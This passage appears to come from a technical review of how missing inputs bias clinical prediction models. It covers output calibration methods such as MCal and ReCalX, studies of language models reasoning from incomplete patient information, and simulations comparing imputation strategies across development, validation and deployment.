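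To fit it, they first run the model on a complete input x and note which class it predicts. They then hide some of the inputs, run the model again on the ablated version x′, and collect the logits z, one for each class. MCal transforms these by

R(z) = Wz + b

where W is a square table of weights and b is a list of constants. The numbers on the diagonal of W stretch or shrink each class's own logit, those off the diagonal let the logit for one class affect the score of another, and b raises or lowers each class by a fixed amount. With m classes there are m² + m numbers to fit. The brain scans have four classes (three kinds of tumour and no tumour), so MCal has 20.

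The fitting procedure looks for the W and b that minimise the average of

−ln( probability that the corrected output gives to the class predicted from the complete input )

over many pairs of complete and ablated inputs. In an illustration from the paper, the frozen model gives an ablated scan a 70% probability of "healthy" and 30% of "tumor", and MCal changes these to 40% and 60%. The true diagnosis plays no part in the fitting. MCal learns to make the model with hidden inputs agree with the same model without them.

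This loss function is convex in W and b, so the fitting can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Sridhar and colleagues regard this guarantee as rare in deep learning. It makes the method quick and repeatable, and their test runs took five seconds or less. However, it guarantees only the best fit to the chosen target, not that the target is a good one.

The skew depends on how much is missing, so they recommend fitting a separate calibrator for each ablation rate, the fraction of inputs hidden. The software would use one W and b when 10% of inputs are hidden and another at 20%. For rates in between, it would use the pair fitted at the nearest rate.

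### Results on eight medical datasets

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal with a vision transformer on three sets of medical images (brain MRI scans, CheXpert chest X-rays and BreakHis slides of breast tissue), with the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of medical exam questions (MedQA and MedMCQA), and with XGBoost on three tables of measurements (PhysioNet, Breast Cancer, and CTG, from fetal heart rate monitoring). They hid up to 15/16 of each image and up to nine tenths of the words or measurements.

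The table compares MCal with five other remedies by their class-frequency shift, averaged over ablation rates, where zero means no shift. "Replaced" means using a different fill, such as the average colour instead of black. "Retrained" means training the model further on inputs in which each part is hidden with probability one half. "Architecture" means using any ability the model has to skip missing parts, such as XGBoost's default branches. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling are standard ways to adjust a classifier's confidence.

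| Dataset | Unmodified | Replaced | Retrained | Architecture | Temperature | Platt | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.127 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.165 | 0.202 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.186 | 0.166 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.0268 | 0.157 | 0.095 | 0.0009 |
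| MedMCQA | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.781 | 0.113 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.0050 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.102 | 0.108 | 0.00002 |
| CTG | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.106 | 0.092 | 0.0034 |

MCal reduced the shift at least 15-fold on every dataset and did better than retraining on seven of the eight. The exception was the brain scans, where retraining left about a tenth as much shift as MCal did. XGBoost's default branches considerably increased the shift on two of the three tables. A tree can only learn where to send missing values if some were missing during training.

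Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Sridhar and colleagues describe both the unmodified model and the replacement method in the tables as filling in the mean, so the two columns should match. Instead, they differ by about 40% on Breast Cancer and by a third in the other direction on CTG. Either the procedures differed in a way the paper doesn't describe, or results vary a lot between runs. The gap between MCal and retraining on PhysioNet, 0.0050 against 0.0056, is much smaller than these differences.

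The comparison with retraining was also uneven. Retraining produced one model for all ablation rates, while MCal had a separate calibrator for each. In an appendix, Sridhar and colleagues report that a single MCal calibrator typically does worse than retraining, and they suspect that specialisation explains much of MCal's advantage. When they trained for longer, retraining did better than MCal in some cases. The table still shows that about 20 parameters per ablation rate can remove most of the shift in class frequencies, which is striking for so few, but it doesn't establish that correcting the outputs is better than retraining.

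### Why temperature scaling could not have worked

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by one positive number, T. A T above 1 makes the predictions less confident, and a T below 1 makes them more confident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found the method surprisingly effective for overconfident networks. Developers choose T on data set aside from training, by minimising the same kind of loss as MCal but with the true classes as the target.

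Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, so the largest logit stays the largest. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the predicted class therefore never changes. Class-frequency shift depends only on predicted classes, so temperature scaling can't alter it. Its column in the table should be identical to the unmodified model's, and on seven datasets it nearly is, with differences of at most 3%. These differences could come from hiding a different random set of patches or words.

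On MedMCQA, however, the shift is 0.781 under temperature scaling, against 0.189 for the unmodified model. Temperature scaling with a positive T cannot have caused that increase. The 0.781 is most likely a misprint, perhaps for 0.181, which would be in line with the other rows. Alternatively, the two numbers may come from different samples of questions, or the fitting may have allowed T to go below zero, which would reverse the model's ranking of the answers. In any case, MCal's advantage over temperature scaling on this measure is not evidence about which of them gives better probabilities.

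Platt scaling could plausibly have corrected the shift. For two classes, it replaces the logit z with az + b, and the constant b can change a patient's prediction from "well" to "ill". Its multiclass version, vector scaling, gives each class its own multiplier and constant. *probly* (2026) explains that vector scaling can correct errors that differ between classes, which a single temperature can't. It is MCal's formula with the off-diagonal entries of W set to zero. But Platt scaling reduced the shift on only four of the eight datasets, and never by as much as half.

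The extra weights in W may not be the main reason MCal does better. Guo and colleagues assume that calibration data resemble the data the model will later receive. If Sridhar and colleagues followed that procedure exactly, they fitted the standard methods on complete inputs but MCal on ablated ones. They also suggest restricting W to its diagonal when there are many classes and few examples. Fitting a version of Platt scaling on ablated inputs at each ablation rate would show how much the off-diagonal weights contribute.

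### What the layer learns

We can compare MCal's answer with the correct one using the theory section's example of a clinic with one test. The model is logit = −3 + 4T, where T again means the test result, not a temperature. The risk is 73.1% after a positive result and 4.7% after a negative one, and 30% of patients would test positive. If the result is missing by accident, the correct risk is 25.3%.

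Suppose the clinic fits MCal by replacing tested patients' results with zero. These patients then all have a logit of −3, so MCal must give them all the same probability. Each patient's target is the class the full model predicts at a 50% threshold, which is "ill" after a positive test and "well" after a negative one. The single probability that best fits these targets is 30%, the share of patients the full model classifies as ill.

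MCal's answer of 30% is much closer to the correct 25.3% than the 4.7% from filling in zero or the 14.2% from filling in the mean. But MCal estimates how often the full model predicts "ill", which in this example happens to be similar to how often patients are ill. If the weight of the test were 2.5 instead of 4, a positive result would mean a risk of 37.8%. The full model would never predict a risk above 50%, so every target would be "well", and MCal would push the probability for a patient with no result toward zero, when the correct answer would be 14.6%. Many clinical models predict outcomes that few patients have, and doctors often act on risks of 5%, 10% or 20%. For such a model, MCal would push the predicted risk toward zero for patients with missing data.

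A similar problem affects patients with nothing missing. Sridhar and colleagues include zero in their list of ablation rates, and at that rate the target is whichever class already has the highest logit. Multiplying all the logits by a larger number always brings the output closer to this target, so there is no best W. If the fitting stopped at a factor of five, the prediction for a patient with a positive test would rise from 73.1% to 99.3%. The obvious remedy is to leave predictions for complete records uncorrected.

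Fitting MCal to the full model's probabilities instead of its predicted classes would fix both problems in this example. The best constant would be 0.30 × 73.1% + 0.70 × 4.7%, or 25.3%, which is the average the theory requires, and the loss would still be convex. Fitting to the patients' actual diagnoses would give the same number and would also correct errors that the model makes on complete records.

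Neither change would help MCal identify which input is missing. It receives only the logits and the fraction of inputs hidden, and with ten inputs, "half are missing" covers 252 patterns. Suppose the clinic's model also records eye colour, which has no effect on the risk, and that half of the patients are missing the test while the other half are missing their eye colour. Both groups have one of two inputs missing, so they share a calibrator. A patient with no test result and a patient with a negative one both have a logit of −3, so MCal must give them the same risk, which is 17.6% when it is fitted to predicted classes. That is nearly four times what it should be for the patient who tested negative. It is too low for the patient with no result, and just below the 20% at which the clinic orders a scan.

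### Scoring against what happened to patients

As in the earlier blood-test example, class-frequency shift penalises correct probabilities in this clinic. With every result available, the model classifies 30% of patients as ill. Without the test, a predictor that correctly gives everyone a risk of 25.3% classifies nobody as ill, so its shift is ln(1 / 0.7) = 0.357. The unmodified model's shift is smaller than this on all eight medical datasets.

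A better score compares the predicted probabilities with outcomes. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, use a calibration error based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probability the model gives a patient and the fraction of patients given that probability who have the disease. The error is the average of this divergence over patients. The table shows both measures for five ways of handling a test result that is missing by accident.

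| Rule for the missing test | Predicted risk | Class-frequency shift | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in zero | 4.7% | 0.357 | 0.241 |
| Fill in the mean | 14.2% | 0.357 | 0.042 |
| MCal | 30% | 0.357 | 0.006 |
| Correct probability | 25.3% | 0.357 | 0 |
| Invent a result at random | 73.1% for 30% of patients, 4.7% for the rest | 0 | 0.317 |

Assigning a made-up positive result to a random 30% of patients scores perfectly on class-frequency shift but has the worst calibration error of the five rules. The other four rules all have the same class-frequency shift, even though one is exactly right and another is off by a factor of five.

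This example is extreme because the patients have nothing else on record, and the measure is fairer when a scan still shows the tumour. But the published averages include scans with 15 of every 16 patches hidden and exam questions with nine words in ten replaced, which no one could be expected to answer reliably. On a four-option exam, a model that guessed letters at random in the right proportions would have a shift of zero and be right about a quarter of the time. MCal's shift of 0.0009 on MedQA means that the language model no longer favours particular letters when the question is unreadable, which is an improvement but does not make its answers correct.

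Sridhar and colleagues also checked accuracy against the true answers on the brain scans, MedQA and PhysioNet. They found that MCal's accuracy was comparable to or better than the unmodified model's at each ablation rate. In a September 2025 draft, they add that MCal can occasionally lower accuracy because it learns from the model's own predictions on complete inputs, including the wrong ones. They don't report calibration against patients' diagnoses, which a doctor would need to know about to interpret a predicted risk of 25%.

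Decker and colleagues also clarify what a masking experiment should be looking for. They prove a result that amounts to splitting a model's average loss, with some inputs hidden, into three parts:

loss = uncertainty about the outcome − information in the model's outputs + calibration error

Hiding a useful test removes information that no correction to the outputs can restore, but a rise in calibration error is avoidable. Class-frequency shift mixes the two effects. In the clinic, none of the five rules has any information about a patient's missing result, so they differ only in calibration error.

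### Correcting confidence instead of the class

Decker and colleagues measured this error in ordinary neural networks on four non-medical tabular datasets and on ImageNet. Hiding inputs produced large errors in most of the networks, and the errors usually grew as more inputs were hidden, but ResNet-50's errors were largest when only a small part of the image was hidden.

Ordinary temperature scaling often worsened calibration when inputs were missing. On tabular data, where the researchers replaced removed values with the mean, a temperature fitted to complete inputs increased the average calibration error in seven of eight cases. For a vision transformer on ImageNet with regions set to zero, it raised the largest calibration error from 0.262 to 0.306. A developer who calibrates a model on complete records may therefore worsen its predictions for patients with missing data.

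Their own method, ReCalX, uses a different temperature for each range of ablation rates, typically ten ranges. They fit the temperatures on ablated inputs, with the true classes as the target, using only 200 examples from each dataset and ten random ablations of each example per range. The vision transformer's largest error fell to 0.008. On the tabular data, the largest error fell by 7% to 92%, and by at least 75% in six of the eight cases.

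Unlike MCal, ReCalX is fitted to true classes, so it doesn't treat the full model's prediction of illness as proof that the patient is ill. In the clinic, ReCalX would divide the filled-in logit of −3 by a temperature of 2.76 and get exactly 25.3%. But a temperature can only move a prediction toward or away from 50%, not across it. If 70% of the clinic's patients would test positive, the correct risk for someone with no result would be 52.6%, and no temperature could raise the 4.7% prediction past 50%. Similarly, a scan misclassified as healthy would still be classified as healthy, only with less confidence.

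Decker and colleagues chose this restriction because they want to explain the original model, so the correction shouldn't change its answers. Sridhar and colleagues object that ReCalX corrects confidence but not the skew toward certain classes. Both are right about the other's method, since ReCalX can't undo a wrong class and MCal doesn't aim at the true probability. A developer could combine the two by fitting MCal's Wz + b to true diagnoses, which could correct both the class and the confidence. The combined correction would give the right answer in the clinic whether 30% or 70% of patients were positive.

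### Better explanations

Both groups say they aim to improve explanations, and both have some evidence that they do. Decker and colleagues ranked each model's inputs by importance, removed the top ones and retrained the model without them. If the ranking is good, the new model should do much worse. On electricity price data, removing the top three inputs raised the loss by 33% when the ranking came from ReCalX, and by 24% when it came from the original model. This test is fairly demanding, because the retrained model can make up for the loss of an input that didn't matter.

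Sridhar and colleagues tested explanations of the brain-scan model from LIME and SHAP, a similar method. They kept only the regions that the explanation marked as most important and measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer fell. It fell less with MCal, which suggests that the marked regions were the right ones. However, a correction that only lowered the model's confidence in every prediction would also reduce the fall, even if the ranking of regions had not improved.

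They also corrected the outputs of GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, on an exam question about drug side effects. LIME then gave more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a well-known sign of cyclophosphamide poisoning, and less to "suprapubic", which only describes a location. The researchers note that medical experts would still need to check whether such explanations are more faithful.

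They also list several limits of MCal. It needs the model's logits, which companies don't always release, and it can overfit when there are many classes and few examples. It doesn't correct other biases in the model or data. They call missingness bias "superficial" because a linear correction removed most of it from the models they tried, but they acknowledge that other kinds of model may be harder to correct.

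### Hiding tests at random

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose what to hide without regard to how ill the patient was. *ICYM²I* (Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2026) lists cost, equipment failure and a judgement that the result won't be informative as real causes of missing data. Of these, only equipment failure is much like the researchers' masking.

In the selective version of the clinic, staff test only the half of their patients who look ill. The clinic has to fit MCal on these tested patients, because fitting requires complete inputs that it can then hide. The full model classifies half of them as ill, so MCal learns to predict a 50% risk for anyone without a result. The correct risk for an untested patient is 11.6%, but staff using MCal's estimate would scan every untested patient.

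A better target doesn't solve this. MCal would give an untested patient 38.9% if it were fitted to the full model's probabilities. Both MCal and ReCalX would give the same figure if they were fitted to the tested patients' true diagnoses, because 38.9% of tested patients have the disease. That figure is correct for a patient who looked ill enough to test and whose sample then went missing. To get 11.6%, the clinic would have to fit the correction to the outcomes of patients whom staff left untested. A masking experiment can't include those patients, because it starts from complete records and they have none.

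## Experiments with language models given incomplete patient information

The models in the earlier sections have fixed lists of inputs, so software can usually tell which ones are missing. A language model instead takes free text, such as some symptoms and a few test results typed in by a doctor or patient, which has no empty fields to mark the facts that were left out.

An unmentioned finding is ambiguous. If a note about a headache doesn't mention a stiff neck, the doctor may have checked and found nothing worth writing down, or may never have checked. If staff in the selective clinic from the theory section recorded only positive results, a reader couldn't tell untested patients from those who tested negative, just as when missing results were filled in with zero.

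*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests whether three language models can distinguish a finding that a complete record rules out from one that an incomplete record leaves unknown. With a plain prompt, all three were more likely to conclude "no" from an incomplete record than to stay unsure about a complete one. Spelling out the rules improved their accuracy. Encouraging them to abstain reduced unjustified "no" answers but increased needless uncertainty.

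*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran et al., 2026) illustrates the danger with a 41-year-old woman who tells a triage tool that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage), and the tool doesn't ask. It advises against a lumbar puncture, which could detect the blood, and assigns her to routine follow-up.

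### Leaving questions out of a consultation

Auger and Scott (2026) tested this kind of case on a large scale in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*. They simulated consultations with patients who each had one of 33 causes of headache or facial pain. A scripted doctor asked about 8 to 40 clinical features, and a small language model worded the patient's replies from a known set of facts. The transcripts included the doctor's questions, so a reader could distinguish symptoms the patient had denied from symptoms the doctor had not asked about.

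Auger and Scott gave the transcripts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI has since superseded. With the full history, GPT-5.2 included the right diagnosis in its list for 97.5% of patients, and GPT-5-mini for 84.9%. With a fifth of the history, both models still listed migraine and tension headache whenever either was the cause, but listed subarachnoid haemorrhage and meningitis in no more than half of the cases.

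| | GPT-5.2, full history | GPT-5.2, one fifth | GPT-5-mini, full history | GPT-5-mini, one fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of diagnoses listed | 5.28 | 5.27 | 5.42 | 5.26 |
| Declined to decide on a scan or lumbar puncture | 5.2% | 13.8% | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Emergencies sent to routine follow-up or self-care | 7.0% | 42.9% | 9.3% | 54.8% |

Some of the drop in urgency may have come from the models reasonably judging an emergency unlikely. About a fifth of the simulated patients had an emergency, far more than is usual among people who complain of a headache, and a model reading one transcript couldn't know that. Even where that judgement was sensible, the advice was unsafe, because a small chance of a brain haemorrhage is still a reason to see someone quickly. The triage question offered four levels of urgency and no way to ask for more information. The questions about scans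 and lumbar punctures let the models answer that it was "inappropriate to decide", but they seldom did.

One of the study's most alarming results probably comes from very few patients. Auger and Scott report that with 40% of the history or less, both models advised against a lumbar puncture in every case of subarachnoid haemorrhage that called for one. Across all such cases, GPT-5.2 advised against it in 12.5% and GPT-5-mini in 18.8%, which would fit 2 and 3 patients out of 16. If both results cover the same group, "every case" means at most two patients for GPT-5.2 and three for GPT-5-mini.

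How much accuracy a model loses also depends on which information is missing. In *MedClarify* (2026), Wong, Heesen and colleagues removed one category of information at a time from 469 published cases and exam questions, and asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, for a diagnosis. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results, 16.6 without imaging, 7.2 without symptoms and 7.1 without the physical examination. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), Qwen3-30B answered 86% of one set of exam questions correctly with all the patient information and 58% with limited information.

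As in the masking experiments, some of this loss is unavoidable. To measure the avoidable part, researchers need the model's stated probabilities and the patients' known outcomes, preferably from patients whose tests were missing in practice rather than removed for the experiment.

### Telling a model what a missing test means

Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, ran such a study on 500 emergency admissions to a coronary care unit, taken from the public hospital records in MIMIC-IV. The prompt gave the measurements from the first 48 hours and asked for the probability that the patient would die during the stay. The gaps were the ones that doctors had actually left. The researchers varied the prompt in three ways:

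- *Serialization*, or how the record becomes text. The prompt either left out unmeasured tests or listed them as "Not measured".
- *Instructions*. An implicit version told the model to analyse why values were missing and whether this might be informative. An explicit version told it that a missing value reflects a clinician's decision that the patient is stable, and should count as a protective sign.
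- *In-context learning*. The prompt included the records and outcomes of 20 or 50 other patients.

The answers were scored by log-loss, the average of −ln(probability given to what happened). Lower scores are better, and predicting 50% for every patient gives 0.693. Each patient's record was run through the model five times, or 25 times with examples, because the stated probability varies between replies.

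Kobayashi and colleagues explain the possible gains with a bias-variance decomposition. Let p* be the correct missingness-conditional probability, q the model's average stated probability under a given prompt, and q* the closest that any prompt could bring the model to p*. Their theorem is

average D_KL(p* ‖ q) = average D_KL(p* ‖ q*) + average D_KL(q* ‖ q)

The first term on the right is the bias, which no prompt can remove, although a larger or specially trained model might have less of it. The second is the variance, or estimation error, which better prompts and more examples can reduce. Log-loss equals the left-hand side plus the unavoidable uncertainty about the outcome. That uncertainty is the same for any two prompts, so the one with the lower log-loss is closer to p*, even though p* is unknown.

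The equation doesn't hold in general. Suppose the correct risk is 30% and the available prompts can only make a model predict 40% or 50%. For the 50% prediction, the left side is 0.082, but the terms on the right add up to 0.042. The error is in the last step of the proof, which replaces an average over real outcomes with an average over the outcomes q* predicts. The split works if the second term is defined as the extra log-loss from using a worse prompt than the best one. The experimental results don't depend on the error.

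The table gives the log-loss for each model. The last three columns all list missing tests as "Not measured" as well.

| Model | Gaps left out | Gaps marked | Implicit instruction | Explicit instruction | Explicit, with 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 1.069 | 1.047 | 0.878 | 0.836 | 0.391 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.618 | 0.633 | 0.609 | 0.507 | 0.510 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.533 | 0.534 | 0.568 | 0.426 | 0.515 |
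| Qwen3 32B | 0.595 | 0.572 | 0.644 | 0.489 | 0.477 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.640 | 0.617 | 0.788 | 0.516 | not reported |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.643 | 0.649 | 0.763 | 0.595 | not reported |

Marking the missing information made almost no difference. Asking the models to work out what the gaps meant made the four largest models worse, and the larger Qwen models tended to raise their risk estimates, as if a missing test were a bad sign. MedGemma, a version of Gemma trained further on medical text, did no better when asked to interpret the gaps than when they were only marked. All six models improved when told explicitly that a missing test was reassuring. For Qwen3 14B, the average calibration error fell from 26 to 18 percentage points.

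It is less clear that the explicit instruction taught the models to use missingness. Without the instruction, average calibration errors ranged from 26 to 54 points, which suggests that the models greatly overestimated the risk, since most patients in the group survive. Any reassuring sentence might have improved the score by lowering every estimate. Kobayashi and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. The instruction tended to improve predictions for the same patients as adding missing indicators to a logistic regression did. An equally reassuring instruction that didn't mention missing tests would have been a useful control.

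The examples helped the 4B model greatly, but the 14B model did better with the explicit instruction alone. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that calibration is best with the instruction and 50 examples together, but in their own results this holds only for the 4B and 32B models. They attribute the worst errors to overconfidence. After seeing examples of very ill patients who died, the models predicted death with near certainty for similar patients who survived.

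The study's logistic regression, fitted to 2,699 patients, had a log-loss of 0.579 without missing indicators and 0.518 with them, so knowing which values were missing improved its predictions. Several of the language models' scores are lower still, but the regression is a weak baseline. Its calibration error was 28 points, which is implausibly large for an ordinary logistic regression tested on patients like those it was fitted to. The fitting may have given deaths extra weight. If fewer than about 13% of the patients died, predicting the average risk for every patient would have scored better than anything in the table.

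The explicit instruction also suits only some kinds of missing data. It would be wrong while the laboratory analyser was broken, or for a patient at home who typed in only half of a blood report. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that a user can change a prompt to fit the setting, which is much easier than retraining a conventional model after a missingness shift. However, the user has to know why the values are missing.

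### Asking for the missing fact

MCal, which evened out a language model's answers on MedQA and MedMCQA, can't correct a model that returns only text. But in a conversation, a language model can ask for the missing information, which a risk calculator can't do.

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models 50 synthetic cases, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence. The models could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician, and they weren't told how much evidence was hidden. They disagreed on what to do in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for another fact in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the evidence, and in 50% when it had all of it. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases with 75% of the evidence, and in the same share with all of it. GPT-5.6 Terra handed cases to a clinician more often than Gemini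 did. OpenAI and Google have since released newer generations of their models.

When Qwen asked for more information, Yang and Wu let it choose a question from a list of the hidden facts, and compared the result with revealing one of those facts at random. Qwen then diagnosed 43.8% of cases correctly when it chose the question and 38.1% when the fact was random, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also gave more diagnoses when it chose, and about 65% of them were right, compared with 67% with random facts. Choosing the question may have made the model more likely to answer without making its answers more reliable.

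Wong and colleagues obtained better results by calculating which question to ask. Their system, MedClarify, has the language model list possible diagnoses with probabilities and propose questions. It then estimates how much the answer to each question can be expected to reduce the entropy of the probabilities, which is zero when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. MedClarify counts closely related diseases as partly the same, so separating two types of pneumonia adds little to a question's score. It asks the question with the largest expected reduction, updates the probabilities and repeats.

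With every category of information masked, MedClarify's accuracy was 36% to 48% on the three datasets. This was about 6 points above a system that chose its own questions without the calculation and 27 points above a model that asked nothing, so most of the gain came from asking any questions at all. Wong and colleagues describe the 27-point gain as a 48% reduction in errors, but the error rate fell by only about a third, from about 83% to 57%. The questions were answered by a simulated patient with access to the full record, whereas a real patient often can't supply a laboratory result.

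In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), 32 models requested facts one at a time. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, was 68.1% accurate overall. Models that collected more of the available information tended to score higher (correlation 0.69), but stronger models may simply be better at both collecting and using facts.

### Declining to answer

A model can withhold its answer when nobody can supply a missing fact. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all now superseded, on 861 health questions. When questions lacked context that physicians considered necessary but contained no obvious sign of danger, the share of inappropriately definite answers ranged from 73% for GPT-5.4 to 96% for DeepSeek R1. The share was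 only 5% to 36% when incomplete questions sounded urgent. The models were evidently responding more to alarming words than to missing facts, so a patient who doesn't mention that her headache began suddenly may still get a definite answer.

A prompt that encouraged caution reduced such answers by 4 to 8 points across the full set of questions. This improvement was small, but the prompt didn't make the models noticeably more hesitant on questions with enough context. Other language models graded the answers, which adds some uncertainty to all of these figures.

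Many tests of abstention remove the correct option from a multiple-choice question and leave the patient's details intact. On one such set, Handler and colleagues found that the models picked a wrong option 55% to 81% of the time. A cautious prompt cut Grok 3's rate from 75% to 29%, but it also reduced the number of answerable questions Grok got right. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that offering an explicit option to abstain helped far more than using a larger model or more advanced prompting. These experiments test whether a model will reject a bad set of options, not whether it will notice missing patient information, such as a blood pressure reading that was never taken.

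Work on stated confidence has a similar limitation. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 exam questions and added warnings that clinical details might be missing, but did not remove any details. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%, and its stated confidence was slightly too low. Because the questions were still complete, it would have been reasonable for a model to keep its confidence unchanged despite the warnings.

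### Recalibrating a stated probability

A hospital can also correct the probability after the model outputs it. The software converts the probability to a logit z, applies the Platt formula az + b, and converts the result back to a probability. Fitting a and b requires past patients with known outcomes, but no access to the model's internals. Probabilities of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite logit, so the software has to move them slightly toward 50% first.

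Suppose a language model predicts 50% for every untested patient in the selective clinic, where the correct figure is 11.6%. Subtracting 2.03 from the logit fixes this, but the same correction would lower the prediction for a patient with a positive test from 73.1%, which is correct, to 26.3%. The clinic therefore needs separate corrections for patients with and without the result, but free text has no field showing whether the result is present. Someone has to decide which facts matter and have software check each note for them, which requires the kind of fixed input list that the language model seemed to make unnecessary.

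## Simulation studies: matching development, validation and deployment

In a simulation, researchers write the rule that gives each patient an outcome, so they know every patient's correct probability. They also write the rule that removes values, so they can make a lactate value missing because it is low or because the patient will recover. This lets them measure missing-input bias directly, even in the untested patients whom masking experiments leave out. But the results hold only for patients who resemble the simulated ones.

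Mi and colleagues point out that inputs can be missing during development, validation (when developers test the finished model on patients whose outcomes they know) and deployment. Teams often handle missing inputs differently at each stage, and most of the simulations examine how that affects the predictions.

### What the software does for one patient

In the invented model from the first section, the score is −3, plus 1 if the patient is over 70, plus 0.5 times the lactate. A 75-year-old arrives with a heart rate of 110 and no lactate result. The other numbers below are also invented.

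- *Mean imputation.* The software looks up a stored average lactate of 2 and predicts a risk of 27%. Developers only have to supply the average, or one average for each age and sex group.
- *Regression imputation.* The software runs a stored equation, such as lactate = 0.3 + 0.02 × heart rate. This gives a lactate of 2.5 and a risk of 32%. Each input that can be missing needs its own equation. If the heart rate is missing too, this equation can't run, and developers have to provide a fallback.
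- *Multiple imputation.* The software draws several plausible lactates, say 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, gets risks of 22%, 32% and 44%, and averages them to 33%. It needs a stored model of how lactate varies among similar patients.
- *Missing indicator.* The software fills in the stored average and adds a weight for the fact that lactate is missing. If that weight is −0.6, the risk is 17%. Developers supply the fill value and the extra weights.
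- *Pattern submodel.* The software switches to a formula that developers fitted only to patients without a lactate, such as a score of −2.4, plus 0.9 if the patient is over 70. The risk is 18%. Developers supply one formula for each pattern, up to 2^P for P inputs.

Developers can also use complete case analysis, which means fitting the model only to patients with no missing data. The resulting model cannot make a prediction for a patient with a missing input unless the software fills in the value.

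A new patient may have a combination of missing inputs that does not occur in the development data, so no pattern submodel exists for that patient. Catoire and colleagues describe a variant, complete-case submodels, that fits each formula to every patient who has at least the inputs it needs. This gives each formula a larger sample and covers unseen patterns, but the formula for patients without a lactate measurement also reflects patients who had one.

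Multiple imputation is the hardest method to deploy. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues, 2022) explains that standard statistical software generally doesn't let developers extract the final imputation model. The proposed workaround is to add each new patient's record to the development data and rerun the whole imputation.

For model development, textbooks recommend using the outcome when drawing imputed values. If patients who died tended to have high lactates, the values drawn for patients who died should be higher too. Draws that ignore the outcome are equally high in patients who died and patients who survived, so the fitted model gives lactate too small a weight. For regression imputation, the advice is to leave the outcome out, because a single value computed from it would put information about the outcome into the input. At deployment,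 nobody knows yet whether the patient will die, so the software has to impute without the outcome, whatever the developers did.

### Six hundred scenarios

Tsvetanova and colleagues ran the most systematic test of how these choices combine. They simulated patients with two inputs, one always recorded and the other missing for 10%, 20% or 50% of patients. A logistic regression on the two inputs determined each patient's risk, and 20% of patients had the outcome. The researchers varied whether the incomplete input was continuous or yes/no, whether the inputs were correlated, and whether the incomplete input affected the outcome. They also simulated five reasons for missing values, and let the reason differ between development and validation. They ran each of the resulting 600 scenarios 100 times, with 100,000 patients for development and 100,000 for validation.

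In each run they developed models using complete case analysis, mean imputation, regression imputation, multiple imputation with and without the outcome, and pattern submodels. They then considered five ways of deploying a model. One required every input. The other four allowed missing inputs and handled them with mean imputation, regression imputation, multiple imputation without the outcome, or pattern submodels.

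They judged the combinations by two yardsticks:

- *Model degradation* is the performance of the fitted model at deployment minus the performance of the true model, the one that generated the data, when the software handles gaps in the same way for both.
- *Validation bias* is the performance that developers measure at validation minus the performance the model will have at deployment.

A set of methods is compatible if both are close to zero. Performance measures include the AUC, the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome) and two measures of calibration. One of these, the calibration slope, is 1 when predictions are spread out correctly, below 1 when they are too extreme, and above 1 when they are too close together.

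The definition of degradation doesn't quite fit the published results. When values are missing by chance, multiple imputation with the outcome recovers the true model's weights, so by this definition it should show no degradation under any deployment strategy. But Tsvetanova and colleagues report that its calibration degrades when mean imputation is used at deployment. They were probably, in effect, comparing the models' calibration with perfect calibration.

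### When staff will measure everything

Some models will be used only on patients with every input recorded, even though their development data have gaps. The table shows which methods worked in this case, apart from having complete development data.

| Why the input is missing | Little degradation if developed with | Unbiased if validated with |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Complete cases, submodels, or multiple imputation with the outcome | The same three |
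| The other input | Complete cases, submodels, or multiple imputation with the outcome | Multiple imputation with the outcome |
| The missing value and the other input | Complete cases or submodels | None |
| The outcome and the other input | Multiple imputation with the outcome | Multiple imputation with the outcome |
| All of these | None | None |

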